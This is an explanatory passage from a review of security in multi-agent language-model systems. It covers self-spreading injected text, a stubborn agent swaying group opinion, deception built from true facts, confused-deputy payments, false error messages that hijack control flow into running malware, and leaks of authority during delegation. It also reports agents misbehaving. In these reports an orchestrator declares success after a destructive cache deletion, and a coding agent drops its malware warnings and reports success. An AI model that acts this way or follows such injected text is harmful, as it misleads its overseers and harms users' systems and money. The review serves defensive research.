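The most effective protection was a short warning in the agents' instructions. Agents were warned that some others had caught "mind viruses", and were instructed to refuse any request that asked them both to do something and to pass the request on to the next agent. This stopped all the action texts. More than 150 attempts to evolve a text that could overcome the warning in Haiku 4.5 produced none that spread beyond the first new agent. Some warned agents persuaded infected ones to remove the text.

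An operator may not need to protect every agent. If a share $v$ of them is immune, the growth factor falls to $kp(1-v)$, which is below 1 when

$$v > 1 - \frac{1}{kp}.$$

With $k = 4$ and $p = 0.55$, making about 55 per cent of agents immune would be enough if the immune agents are spread evenly through the network.

The warning may work less well outside these experiments. Every successful text contained an explicit request to pass it on, which is what the warning tells agents to look for. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that a subtler text, or one that gets a model to ignore its instructions, might get past the warning. A warning worded this broadly could also make agents refuse legitimate requests, such as a planner asking the clerk to tell the buyer about a new deadline.

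There is little evidence so far of mind viruses in real use. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched posts up to March 2026 on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They found about 2,000 posts that tried to spread a mind virus, but a few accounts had written most of them. In the most prominent case, seven accounts posted on a regular schedule, and activity soon faded when they stopped. A few other agents followed the instruction to repost, but there was no sign that anyone then copied them.

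Self-spreading text can also attack availability. *CORBA* (2025) describes a message that keeps an agent busy repeating useless instructions and makes it send the same message to its neighbours. In the paper's formal model, every agent that the first one can message, directly or through others, eventually stops doing useful work. In the purchasing team, the planner would pass the message to the other three agents, and the team wouldn't order any chairs. The attacker wouldn't need access to the payment system or the order file.

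### How one stubborn agent moves a group

An attacker can sway a group without infecting other agents. Suppose five agents discuss whether a supplier is reliable, and one secretly works for the supplier. It gives no hidden instructions and just keeps insisting that the supplier is excellent. In idw's *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026), the researcher Samira Abedini compares such an agent to a neighbour who keeps telling everyone that you make noise at night.

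Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, analysed this attack with the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which sociologists developed to describe how people influence one another's opinions. A simplified version is

$$x_i(t+1) = (1-s)\,x_i(0) + s\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t).$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is agent $i$'s opinion after $t$ rounds, such as the probability it assigns to the supplier being excellent. The number $w_{ij}$ is the weight agent $i$ gives to agent $j$'s opinion, and each agent's weights add up to 1. The number $s$ measures how open an agent is to its peers' opinions. An agent with $s = 0$ always keeps its initial opinion, and one with $s = 1$ gives its initial opinion no special weight.

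According to *Intransigence or compromise* (2026), opinions in this model settle if influence can travel from any agent to any other and at least one agent stays somewhat attached to its initial opinion. Different agents may settle on different values.

Suppose the attacker always holds opinion 1, four honest agents start at 0, and every honest agent gives equal weight to all five, including itself. The honest agents then always share the same opinion. Once that opinion, $x$, has stopped changing, it satisfies

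$$x = s(0.2 \times 1 + 0.8x), \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{0.2s}{1-0.8s}.$$

| Honest agents | Openness $s$ | Where the honest agents settle |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.29 |

The attacker wins at $s = 1$ because it is the only agent that never changes its position, so each round of averaging brings the others a little closer to it. Each of its messages has no more influence than anyone else's. Adding honest agents only delays the result at $s = 1$, but at $s = 0.8$, going from four to nine reduces the attacker's effect from 0.44 to 0.29.

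Small changes in openness can decide a vote. If an agent votes for the supplier whenever its opinion exceeds 0.5, the attacker loses at $s = 0.8$ but wins every vote once $s$ is above about 0.83.

The attacker's position also matters. With $s = 0.8$, an attacker at the centre of a five-agent star brings the others to 0.8, because they receive messages only from the attacker. Adding more outer agents does not lower this figure. If the attacker is an outer agent and the central agent gives its four neighbours equal weight, the central agent settles at about 0.38 and the other outer agents at about 0.31.

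### How well the opinion model fits

Abedini and colleagues compared the model with real discussions among agents running six language models. The agents answered multiple-choice questions about common sense and about which software tool to use, and reported how likely they thought each answer was to be correct. They then exchanged messages for ten rounds. The attacker had instructions to defend a wrong answer.

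The fitted equations explained 85 to 98 per cent of the variation in the agents' opinions, depending on the model and the type of question. When the researchers fitted the equations only up to round seven and used them to predict the last three rounds, the figure was still 77 to 97 per cent.

They also counted how often honest agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one, using only questions that all the honest agents got right without an attacker. In groups of six, as the theory had predicted, this happened most often with the attacker at the centre of a star (65 per cent of cases), less often in a full mesh (33 per cent), and least often with the attacker on the outside of a star (24 per cent).

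One defence was to test every agent on ten practice questions and tell the others how far to trust it. This worked against an attacker that always lied, but greatly helped one that answered the practice questions correctly and lied afterwards. With GPT-OSS-120B, the second attacker's success rate rose from 9 per cent without the defence to 95 per cent with it. Rechecking the agents on a random fifth of the later questions cut it to 15 per cent. The researchers let this attacker know which questions were practice, which they describe as a worst case.

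*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) reached a very different conclusion after measuring 73,080 exchanges among agents running eight small language models. In a model based on averaging, agents can never move outside the range of the group's initial opinions (*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, 2026), so if everyone starts between 0.2 and 0.6, no agent can end at 0.9. The agents Dhayalkar measured often broke this rule, and some moved away from the opinion they had just heard.

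Dhayalkar then used these measurements to simulate groups of 10,000 agents. The outcome depended on each model's own bias and the wording of the messages, and hardly at all on how well connected the agents were. With four of the eight models, the group became confident of false claims without any attacker. Even a small bias is enough. If each exchange raises the average opinion by 0.02, a group that starts at 0.2 will reach 1 after 40 exchanges.

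Model size may partly explain the conflict between the two studies. Dhayalkar's models had at most 9 billion parameters, and in Abedini and colleagues' study the smallest model, with 14 billion, fitted the equations worst. The studies also asked different questions. Topology could strongly affect how far one attacker's influence reaches but have very little effect on which way a group drifts by itself.

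An agent's willingness to adopt others' opinions can be dangerous. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) supports this with larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the agents were very open to one another's opinions, small distortions in their messages built up into a confident but wrong consensus. The distortions did much less damage when the agents stayed attached to their initial views. But agents that are too attached to those views won't learn from another agent that is right.

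### How many faulty agents a group can tolerate

Engineers of distributed systems have long studied how a group can agree when some members may be malicious. They call a fault Byzantine if the faulty member can do anything, including lying, staying silent or telling different members different things. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport and colleagues about generals who must agree on a plan although some are traitors. If $f$ of the $n$ members may be faulty in this way, the classical requirement is

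$$n > 3f.$$

Seven agents can therefore tolerate two Byzantine faults, but not three, which would take ten agents.

The reason is that a group can't wait for everyone to reply, since faulty agents may never do so. It has to decide once $n - f$ agents have answered. Any two sets of $n - f$ agents share at least $n - 2f$ members. If all the shared members are faulty, they can tell one set to buy the chairs and the other to cancel the order. To guarantee at least one honest agent in the overlap, $n - 2f$ must be greater than $f$, which gives $n > 3f$. With seven agents and two faults, the sets have five members and share at least three, so at least one is honest. With three faults, the sets have four members and may share only one, which could be a liar. (Signed messages and a guaranteed limit on delays allow a group to tolerate more faults.)

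*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) notes that $2f + 1$ members are enough if faulty ones can only crash, and it treats a language model's mistakes as this milder kind of fault so that it can use a simple majority vote. This is reasonable if trusted software counts the votes and the mistakes are independent, but an attacker may be able to cause the same mistake in several agents at once.

When a group meets the Byzantine requirement, some procedure can bring its honest agents to agreement, but language models that simply talk to one another may not follow such a procedure. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), groups of agents running small Qwen3 models had to agree on a number and had no reason to prefer one number over another. A single Byzantine agent was enough to ruin the agreement, usually by preventing a decision rather than by getting the others to accept a bad value. *Resilient Consensus in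 Agentic AI* (2026) found that agents could fail to agree even when the group was large enough, and that adding filters from classical algorithms restored agreement in fully connected groups.

In some procedures, a leader proposes each decision, and a malicious leader can cause delays. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) points out that the group has to start again with a new leader each time, so several malicious leaders in a row can delay a decision for a long time.

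The requirement also assumes that $f$ is fixed, but the number of compromised agents can grow while the system runs, as *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes. A group of seven agents with one compromised member meets the requirement, but it no longer does if that member infects two more.

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) warns that copies of one model also undermine the guarantee because they tend to fail together. Suppose a misleading page fools each of seven agents with probability 0.01. If they fail independently, the chance that it fools three or more, and so exceeds the limit, is about 1 in 30,000. If they are copies that always fail on the same pages, the chance is 1 in 100, because a page that fools one agent fools the others too, so all seven vote the wrong way.

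### Misleading a group with true reports

Even a group of honest, independent agents can reach a false conclusion from true statements. Suppose three outside agents, all working for a rival supplier, send the planner these reports:

- The company's usual supplier changed banks in March.
- Two of that supplier's deliveries were late in March.
- A chair manufacturer went bankrupt in March.

All three reports are true, but the bankrupt manufacturer was a different company. The planner may still conclude that its usual supplier is in financial trouble and switch to the rival. Checking each report separately would not help, because none contains an error.

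*Lying with Truths* (2026) describes this kind of attack. The attackers select accurate fragments, such as news items or log entries, and arrange them so that the reader infers a cause that does not exist. A follow-up, *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), separates the truth of each fragment, the support that the fragments give a conclusion when taken together, and whether the reader accepts that conclusion. In symbols, fragments $p_1, \dots, p_n$ can all be true even though

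$$p_1 \wedge p_2 \wedge \dots \wedge p_n \not\models h,$$

which means that together they do not establish the conclusion $h$.

A vote offers little protection if the voters have all read the same reports. The planner might ask the researcher and the clerk whether the supplier is in trouble, and both might say yes because they drew the same mistaken inference from those reports.

The follow-up study includes a monitor that counts a conclusion as grounded only if a single accurate post proves it. This would catch the bankruptcy story, because no single report shows that the company's own supplier is in trouble. But it would probably also reject many sound conclusions, since even comparing two suppliers' prices can take two reports.

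## Capabilities: ability and authority

If a rival's reports falsely convince the planner that its usual supplier is in trouble, the mistake does no harm until an agent acts on it. The effect then depends on that agent's ability and authority, and an agent can have one without the other.

Suppose the researcher can write a flawless payment order but has no access to the company account. An injection might get it to write an order to pay a fraudster, but the bank would reject the order because it has no valid credential. The order is still dangerous if it reaches the buyer, which may mistake it for genuine.

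Suppose the buyer runs on a small, cheap model that often misreads tables, and can pay any amount. It might pay 14,000 euros instead of 1,400 even without an attacker. The model's weak ability also gives little protection against fraud, because the harmful action is easy: a single payment to the wrong account.

*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) makes a similar point about authority. An injection that does little harm to a tightly restricted agent could expose private data through one with broad access to files and stored credentials. This is a judgement, not a measurement, but it follows from the formal model, because the agent can only choose actions from $A_i$, whatever an attacker does to its policy $\pi_i$.

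Removing tools is often too crude a way to limit authority. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, that limits should also cover the details of each call, the data that comes back and what a sub-agent receives. For example, the buyer has to be able to pay, so the useful limits are on whom it pays and how much. Combining permissions that are each harmless can also expose information. An assistant that may read someone's calendar, location, email and contacts could infer a relationship that none of them discloses alone.

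### Capability tokens

The word "capability" has another meaning in operating-system security, where it refers to an unforgeable token that names a resource and permits its holder to use it. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) contrasts these tokens with access control lists. A list for the order file might allow the clerk to write to it and the other three agents to read it. When the clerk asks for the file by name, the system looks for the clerk on the list. With a capability, the clerk presents a token that both identifies the file and proves that the clerk has permission to use it.

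An access list has to name everyone who may use a resource, which is awkward when users keep appearing and disappearing. Miller and colleagues described this problem for computer processes, but it also applies to agents that create short-lived helpers. A researcher with a token for one document can pass it to a helper without asking an administrator to add the helper to a list.

The owner can still withdraw access later. In the method Miller and colleagues describe, the planner would give the researcher a token for a small forwarding program rather than for the file. The program passes requests to the file until the planner switches it off. The researcher's token then becomes useless, as do any copies the researcher has given to helpers.

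### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to files there.

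The same directory held the company's billing file. A customer gave that file's name as the destination for debugging output. The customer had no right to change the file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite it and the billing information was lost.

The compiler was a deputy because it acted for others, and it was confused because it had authority from two sources and could not specify which it was using. Blocking output to the whole directory would have stopped some legitimate requests, and a list of sensitive files would have needed constant updates. Tymshare added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

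Capabilities avoid the confused deputy problem. The compiler would hold a token for the statistics file, and the customer would have to supply a token for the output file. A customer with no right to write to the billing file would have no token for it. UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy*, which share Hardy's title, give an everyday example from Unix. A program uses a number called a file descriptor to refer to an open file, but it can't gain access to another file by guessing a number. It has to inherit the descriptor or receive it from another program.

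Hardy points out that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it. It became unsafe when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. An agent can also become unsafe when it gets a new permission, even if its model and instructions stay the same.

The purchasing team's buyer is a deputy too. Suppose an employee who may spend up to 500 euros on office supplies asks for a 900-euro television, described as a "display unit". The planner forwards the request, and the buyer, which can spend up to 10,000 euros, pays the invoice. The bank sees a valid credential and an amount within the buyer's limit. The buyer has used its own authority to pay an amount and a payee chosen by the employee. The fraudster who planted an account number in the order file had no authority at all and exploited the buyer in the same way.

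A capability token could stop the television purchase. When the employee places an order, trusted software could issue a token that permits one payment of up to 500 euros to an approved supplier. The buyer would need that token to pay, so the 900-euro payment would fail even if the buyer treated it as legitimate. But the token is only as reliable as the information used to create it. If the software copies the payee's account number from the poisoned order file, the token authorises a payment to the fraudster.

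Language models make confused deputies harder to prevent. Surapani and colleagues note that an agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt, that its authority is spread over people, agents and services, and that a hostile request can arrive inside an email instead of as an explicit command. Reid and colleagues add that developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them. They also describe a variant in which an agent without a permission creates another agent that has it, then delegates the forbidden action to it.

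### Attacking the plan

An attacker who can influence how an orchestrator divides a task, chooses agents or replans after a failed step may not need access to any tool. Suppose the orchestrator has to buy chairs from the cheapest approved supplier, but a misleading document makes it leave out the word "approved" when it instructs a research agent. The research agent can then follow its instructions correctly and still recommend an unapproved supplier.

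*PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much it matters which agent an attacker reaches. The system tested had a planner, which broke down the user's request, and an executor, which used the tools. The study combined 84 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, workplace chat and office work with attacks that aimed to cause a harmful action, such as a recurring payment to the attacker, or to leak private data. A program checked whether each attack had achieved its goal. The table shows the results for harmful actions.

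| Where the attacker's text entered | GPT-5 mini planner, GPT-5 nano executor (% successful) | Gemini 2.5 Flash for both (% successful) |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's initial input | 82 | 89 |
| Planner's message to the executor | 61 | 85 |
| Executor's report to the planner | 76 | 78 |
| Planner's standing instructions | 84 | 85 |
| Executor's standing instructions | 71 | 85 |

With the GPT models, attacks on the planner clearly worked better, probably because a bad plan affects every later step. With Gemini, the differences were smaller, and it did not matter which agent's standing instructions the attacker changed. The planner also had more effect on ordinary performance. A strong Gemini planner with a weak executor completed about half of the tasks, while systems with the weak model as planner completed about 30 per cent.

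Dong and colleagues assumed an attacker who could already edit the agents' internal messages or standing instructions. Someone who supplies a web page would first have to get its text into those messages or instructions, so these success rates do not show how often an outsider could break into such a system.

Attackers can also target the choice of agent. An outside agent can win tasks by exaggerating its skills, and Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* that a simple label can have a similar effect. They gave orchestrators teams of four sub-agents, one of which had a risky goal, such as following an injected instruction. The orchestrators often saw a label for each sub-agent, such as whether it belonged to the same model family as the orchestrator. The researchers could change a label without changing the underlying model.

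In one run, a user asked for help freeing disk space with an installed cleaning tool, which deleted every cache directory. The researchers had swapped the model-family labels. The orchestrator let an outside model labeled as its own family run the tool, and let a model that was actually from its family only inspect the script. Another sub-agent checked the result after the deletion, and the orchestrator still reported success.

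Across 27,826 valid runs, swapping the family labels nearly tripled how often the orchestrator obtained the risky sub-agent's response. Even when the orchestrator had to consult all four agents, a safer response decided the outcome in only 25 per cent of tasks, though one was available in 84 per cent.

### Hijacking the flow of control

Replanning after an error is useful because agents often run into locked files and broken pages. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) show in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* how an attacker can exploit this replanning with a false error message. They call the attack control-flow hijacking because it changes which agent acts next and what that agent does.

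1. A user asks a team of agents to show the contents of a saved email attachment.
2. The orchestrator sends the job to an agent that reads files.
3. The attachment contains text that looks like a security error and states that the file will open only if someone runs it as a program. The file reader reports the error.
4. The orchestrator treats this as an ordinary setback and asks a code-running agent to run the file.
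5. The program gives the attacker control of the computer.

The attacker never communicates directly with the code runner. Each participant could have run some check, but none had everything needed for a conclusive one.

| Participant | What it could check | What it could not check |
|---|---|---|
| File reader | Whether the error came from the operating system or from the file's own text | Whether the user would agree to run the file |
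| Orchestrator | Whether the user had asked to run anything | Whether the reported error was real, without a further investigation |
| Code runner | Whether the code looked dangerous | Whether the idea of running it came from the user or from the file |
| Operating system | Whether the code runner had permission to run programs | Why it was running this one |

The orchestrator probably had the best chance to stop the attack, because it had the user's original request, which was to see a file, not to run one. But it is also supposed to find another way when a step fails. A filter for relayed injections could miss this one if the file reader's report looked like any other error message.

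Triedman and colleagues tested three open-source frameworks with four models from 2024. In their main experiment, a web page led the team of agents to download and run a malicious program. They used two wordings of the user's request and three kinds of false error, with ten runs of each combination. An attack counted as successful if the agents tried to run the attacker's code, which the researchers intercepted. For comparison, they had the user ask the agents directly to run malicious code.

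| Framework | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, orchestrator with a task ledger | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, simpler orchestrator | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, agents act in a fixed order | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| Crew AI | 62% | 43% | Not tested | Not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |
| Direct request, average over frameworks | 0% | 6% | 37% | 41% |

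GPT-4o never ran the malicious code when the user asked for it directly, but teams of GPT-4o agents ran it in 58 to 90 per cent of hijacking attempts. The attack also worked when the agents took turns in a fixed order, so it does not depend on an orchestrator choosing the wrong agent. (The paper reports average success rates of 45 to 64 per cent per framework. For AutoGen, the plain averages of the figures above are higher, at about 67 to 77 per cent.)

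Three older injection templates succeeded at most 1 per cent of the time. Triedman and colleagues conclude that hijacking is a different kind of attack, which seems a little too strong because the false error is itself a prompt injection. Still, the comparison shows that an attacker's text can work much better when it resembles a status report than when it resembles a command.

In several runs with Crew AI, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote warnings next to the code. But it reported success to the orchestrator without passing on the warnings, so the orchestrator told it to run the program. One AutoGen team finished reading a harmless file, explored the directory without being asked, and ran a malicious file it found there.

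Yang and colleagues note that a hijacked plan, like other stored content, can outlast the message that caused it. If the orchestrator had added "run the attachment" to a shared task list, another agent could have carried it out after the false error was gone from the conversation.

### How authority loses its limits

When an agent delegates a task, it may leave out who asked for the task, why, and what limits they set. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who authorises an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email requests a payment, and the orchestrator passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that its own task was read-only. The finance agent then makes the payment with a valid credential. The call identifies the finance agent to the payment service but doesn't show that the request came from a stranger's email.

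The finance agent's authority to pay is genuine, but the user never authorised a payment as part of this task. *SARC* (2026) traces this type of failure to tools that check the credentials of the agent calling them and ignore the authority of the agents that delegated the work. It proposes that a tool should allow only what every participant in the chain may do:

$$A_{\text{effective}} = A_0 \cap A_1 \cap \dots \cap A_k,$$

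where $A_0$ is what the user authorised for the task and $A_1, \dots, A_k$ are the actions open to the agents in the chain. If the user authorised only reading, the orchestrator may read and send messages, and the finance agent may read and pay, the intersection contains only reading. The payment would fail.

The rule works only if $A_0$ reaches the tool intact. A list of permitted actions also doesn't capture their purpose. An agent that may read employees' addresses to deliver chairs could use the same permission to compile a mailing list. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) therefore attaches a purpose to each grant of authority. Each grant also specifies the data the agent may carry, the operations it may perform, the destinations it may send data to and how many more times the authority may be delegated. A delegated grant can't be broader than the original.

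In one example, a user asks for a summary of a confidential contract, and the orchestrator delegates the formatting to a worker. The contract contains a malicious instruction to send its terms to an outside address. The worker can leak the terms if it can reach that address. If it can create a helper with broader permissions than its own, authority grows as it is passed on. And if the user cancels the task but the worker's access remains valid, the worker can still follow the instruction.

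Time limits only partly solve the last problem. Surapani and colleagues point out that a credential can remain valid after its task ends or expire before the task is done. A call that is appropriate at the first step may no longer be appropriate by the fiftieth. Reid and colleagues write that in long chains of delegation, a permission change has to interrupt agents that are already working, so a check at the start is not enough.

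Narrowing authority at each step can't prevent every leak. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a monitor that ignores the content and quantity of data cannot stop a leak through a destination that is both permitted and visible to outsiders. For example, the purchasing team's researcher must be allowed to use suppliers' enquiry forms, and checking that permission alone can't stop the researcher from typing the company's price limit into one.

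Popular frameworks mostly leave it to developers to limit the authority that agents pass on when they delegate. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) found that LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen do not narrow an agent's authority by default when it delegates. They ran a scripted test on LangGraph and inspected the code of the other two. They also concluded from MCP's specification that its authorisation rules restrict a credential to a particular server but do not narrow it at each delegation. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product that addresses these gaps, so they have an interest in finding them.

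### Does greater ability make agents safer?

A better model may recognise an attack that fools a weaker one. But if the attack does fool it, the better model may carry out the attacker's goal more competently, and its owner may have trusted it with more authority. A simple formula separates these effects:

$$\text{expected loss per attack} = f \times c \times D.$$

Here $f$ is the probability that the attack fools the agent, $c$ is the probability that a fooled agent completes the attacker's goal, and $D$ is the loss if the goal is completed. The figures below are invented.

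| Agent | Fooled, $f$ | Completes the goal, $c$ | Loss, $D$ | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1,000 euros | 100 euros |
| Stronger model, somewhat resistant | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1,000 euros | 180 euros |
| Stronger model, very resistant | 0.05 | 0.9 | 1,000 euros | 45 euros |
| The same model with more authority | 0.05 | 0.9 | 10,000 euros | 450 euros |

Competence matters more when the attacker's goal takes many steps. Even a buyer running on a weak model can make a single payment, so $c$ is already close to 1 and a stronger model can hardly make things worse. In a theft that takes ten steps, the weak model may fail at one of them, so a stronger model can increase the risk.

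Triedman and colleagues found some evidence that more capable models help attackers. In Crew AI, they compared GPT-4o with the weaker GPT-4o mini as orchestrator while keeping the model behind the other agents the same. Attacks succeeded more often with GPT-4o in seven of eight comparisons. For example, when the other agents used GPT-4o, malicious web pages got the team to run code in 62 per cent of attempts with GPT-4o as orchestrator and 17 per cent with GPT-4o mini. The researchers suggest that more advanced orchestrators carry out multi-step attacks more reliably. But in AutoGen, teams that used GPT-4o mini throughout were easier to hijack through web pages than teams that used GPT-4o, so the pattern does not always hold, even among these older models.

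Dong and colleagues also report that systems which performed better on ordinary tasks were easier to attack. Their evidence is weak, since they compared only three pairings of models in each of two families. In their example, one pairing completed about 72 per cent of ordinary tasks, and harmful requests to it succeeded 82.5 per cent of the time. The figures for the other pairing were about 70 and 81 per cent, and differences this small could easily be due to chance.

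More recent results favour stronger models. Mao and colleagues compared a leading model with a cheaper one from the same family in eight pairs of tests, covering four families and three frameworks. Another language model judged each run and scored its final harm, with higher scores being worse. The leading model scored lower in all eight pairs. The table shows the four pairs that used the OpenCode framework.

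| Leading and cheaper model | Harm score, leading | Harm score, cheaper | Acts on contradicted risky advice, leading | Acts on contradicted risky advice, cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna | 20.5 | 27.6 | 48.6% | 75.1% |
| Kimi K3 and K2.6 | 12.6 | 13.6 | 92.0% | 100.0% |
| GLM-5.2 and 4.7 | 17.9 | 34.3 | 77.0% | 86.1% |
| MiniMax M3 and M2.5 | 17.6 | 31.3 | 77.7% | 76.0% |

The last two columns are less encouraging. They show how often the orchestrator followed a risky sub-agent when another sub-agent had contradicted it. The leading model did better in only five of the eight pairs. These percentages probably rest on few cases, because the judge found this failure in only 760 of the 27,826 runs. Still, they suggest that stronger orchestrators avoid harm mainly by means other than changing their decisions when sub-agents disagree.

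The effect of a model's ability on security is also hard to separate from the effect of its training. A company's leading model may resist attacks because it reasons better, or because the company trained it more thoroughly against injections. Of the advanced models that Malla and Siby tested with Telephone Loop, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted, and turning on extended reasoning did not make the others less susceptible. This suggests that resistance depends on something more specific than general ability.

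There is less direct evidence that more capable agents receive more authority, but it seems likely. Surapani and colleagues argue that agents are valuable because they can act flexibly, which tempts developers to give them many tools and broad credentials at the start. They cite a study that counted 177,436 agent tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026 and found that a growing share were designed to take actions. The count does not show which models use these tools, so it supports only the general trend towards agents that can change things.

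A stronger model is probably safer than a weaker one in the same job with the same permissions, at least when its developer has also trained it to resist attacks. The case for giving it broader permissions is much weaker. In the table of invented figures, raising the possible loss tenfold more than cancelled the benefit of a very resistant model. An operator can also reduce $D$ without improving the model. Tran-Truong and colleagues gave injected text to two open models, which proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of 45 cases. A permission check outside the models blocked all of these actions.

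## The argument that safe agents can form an unsafe system

The buyer paid a fraudster because the order file was poisoned, but the clerk had recorded what the planner sent it, and the buyer had paid the account on file. A check on either agent alone would have found nothing wrong. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues claim more generally that security in multi-agent systems is "non-compositional", meaning that agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system. They give no proof, but the argument needs only three premises.

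1. A local check covers one agent: what it sees, what it sends and what it may do.
2. When agents interact, the system combines their information, decisions and authority.
3. Some of the properties that people want to protect depend on the combination.

It follows that a system can violate such a property even though every agent passes its local check. More formally, a property $P$ is compositional if, for any agents $A$ and $B$,

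$$P(A) \wedge P(B) \;\Rightarrow\; P(A \parallel B),$$

where $A \parallel B$ is the system in which the two agents interact. One counterexample is enough to show that a property is not compositional.

The argument concludes only that safe agents can form an unsafe system, not that teams are usually unsafe or less safe than a single agent. Yang and colleagues note that the same architecture may increase or reduce risk, depending on the models, the roles and the property in question. Some properties are compositional. For example, if no agent ever sends a message outside the company, the team never does either. The third premise therefore needs examples, and there is at least one for each thing that interaction combines.

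### Combining information

Let $x$ be a secret bit (a 0 or a 1), such as whether the company will accept a supplier's latest offer. Let $r$ be a random bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and does not depend on $x$. One agent publishes $r$. Another agent, which knows both bits, publishes

$$y = x \oplus r,$$

where $\oplus$, called XOR or "exclusive or", gives 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ.

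| Secret $x$ | Random $r$ | Published $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bit $r$ reveals nothing about $x$, because it is independent of it. The bit $y$ alone reveals nothing either, since

$$P(y = 1 \mid x = 0) = P(r = 1) = \tfrac{1}{2} \quad\text{and}\quad P(y = 1 \mid x = 1) = P(r = 0) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Whatever the secret is, $y$ looks like the toss of a fair coin. But anyone who sees both bits can compute

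$$r \oplus y = r \oplus (x \oplus r) = x.$$

No filter that checks one output at a time can catch this leak. Checking every pair of outputs would catch it here but not in general. With three agents, two can publish independent random bits $r_1$ and $r_2$ while the third publishes $x \oplus r_1 \oplus r_2$. Any two of these outputs reveal nothing about $x$, but XORing all three gives $x$.

The example is artificial, because the second agent has to know the random bit that the first one publishes. It proves that such a leak is possible, not that it is common. An ordinary leak of the same kind needs no random bits. Suppose the researcher tells a supplier that the company wants forty chairs, and the planner mentions to the same supplier's sales agent that the budget is 8,000 euros. Neither figure gives the company's price limit, but dividing one by the other gives 200 euros a chair. (Unlike the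 random bits, each of these figures does narrow the possibilities a little.)

### Combining decisions and authority

Suppose the company buys from a supplier if and only if the supplier is reliable and the price is fair. Three agents give their opinions.

| | Is the supplier reliable? | Is the price fair? | Buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
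| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent applies the rule correctly, but the majority's answers break it. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. An attacker who can decide whether to count the votes on the two reasons or on the purchase itself can choose the outcome without compromising any of the three agents.

Two agents can together have authority that neither has alone. Suppose the clerk can add suppliers to an approved list but can't make payments, and the buyer can pay only suppliers on that list. An attacker who can influence both can pay anyone by getting the clerk to add the recipient to the list and the buyer to make the payment.

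Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, puts this in a general form. A rule $S \to T$ means that whoever has everything in the set $S$ can obtain everything in $T$. The closure of a set of capabilities, $\text{cl}(A)$, is everything that one can reach from $A$ by applying the rules until nothing new appears. If $u_1$ is the power to approve suppliers, $u_2$ the power to pay approved ones and $f$ the forbidden power to pay anyone, the only rule is $\{u_1, u_2\} \to \{f\}$, and

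$$\text{cl}(\{u_1\}) = \{u_1\}, \qquad \text{cl}(\{u_2\}) = \{u_2\}, \qquad \text{cl}(\{u_1, u_2\}) = \{u_1, u_2, f\}.$$

A diagram in which each arrow leads from a single capability to another cannot represent this case. Any path from the pair to $f$ would start at $u_1$ or $u_2$, so one of the two agents could already reach $f$ alone. A safety review that uses such a diagram will therefore miss the danger unless it adds an artificial node for having both capabilities.

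Spera examined 900 sequences of tool use from public benchmarks and found that 42.6 per cent contained a step that needed several things at once. This suggests that rules of this type are common in ordinary tasks, but it does not show how often they lead to a forbidden result.

The paper concludes that better design of the components cannot fix the problem, which goes too far. If the company gave no agent the power to approve suppliers and left that to a person, every combination of agents would be safe from this rule. Likewise, the second agent in the XOR example could not have leaked $x$ if it had been barred from using $x$ in anything it published. Local rules can protect the whole system if they are strict enough, but they then forbid much that would have been harmless. (Spera works for Minerva CQ, a company in California, and has a provisional patent on the method.)

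### An attack in two harmless-looking pieces

In *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) tested a two-part attack on language models. In their simulated system, a client agent divides a user's request and sends each part to one of several remote agents, such as one for flights and one for hotels. The attacker writes the user's request, which includes a key phrase, and has added a template to the hidden instructions of one remote agent. The attacker designs the phrase and the template to each look harmless alone.

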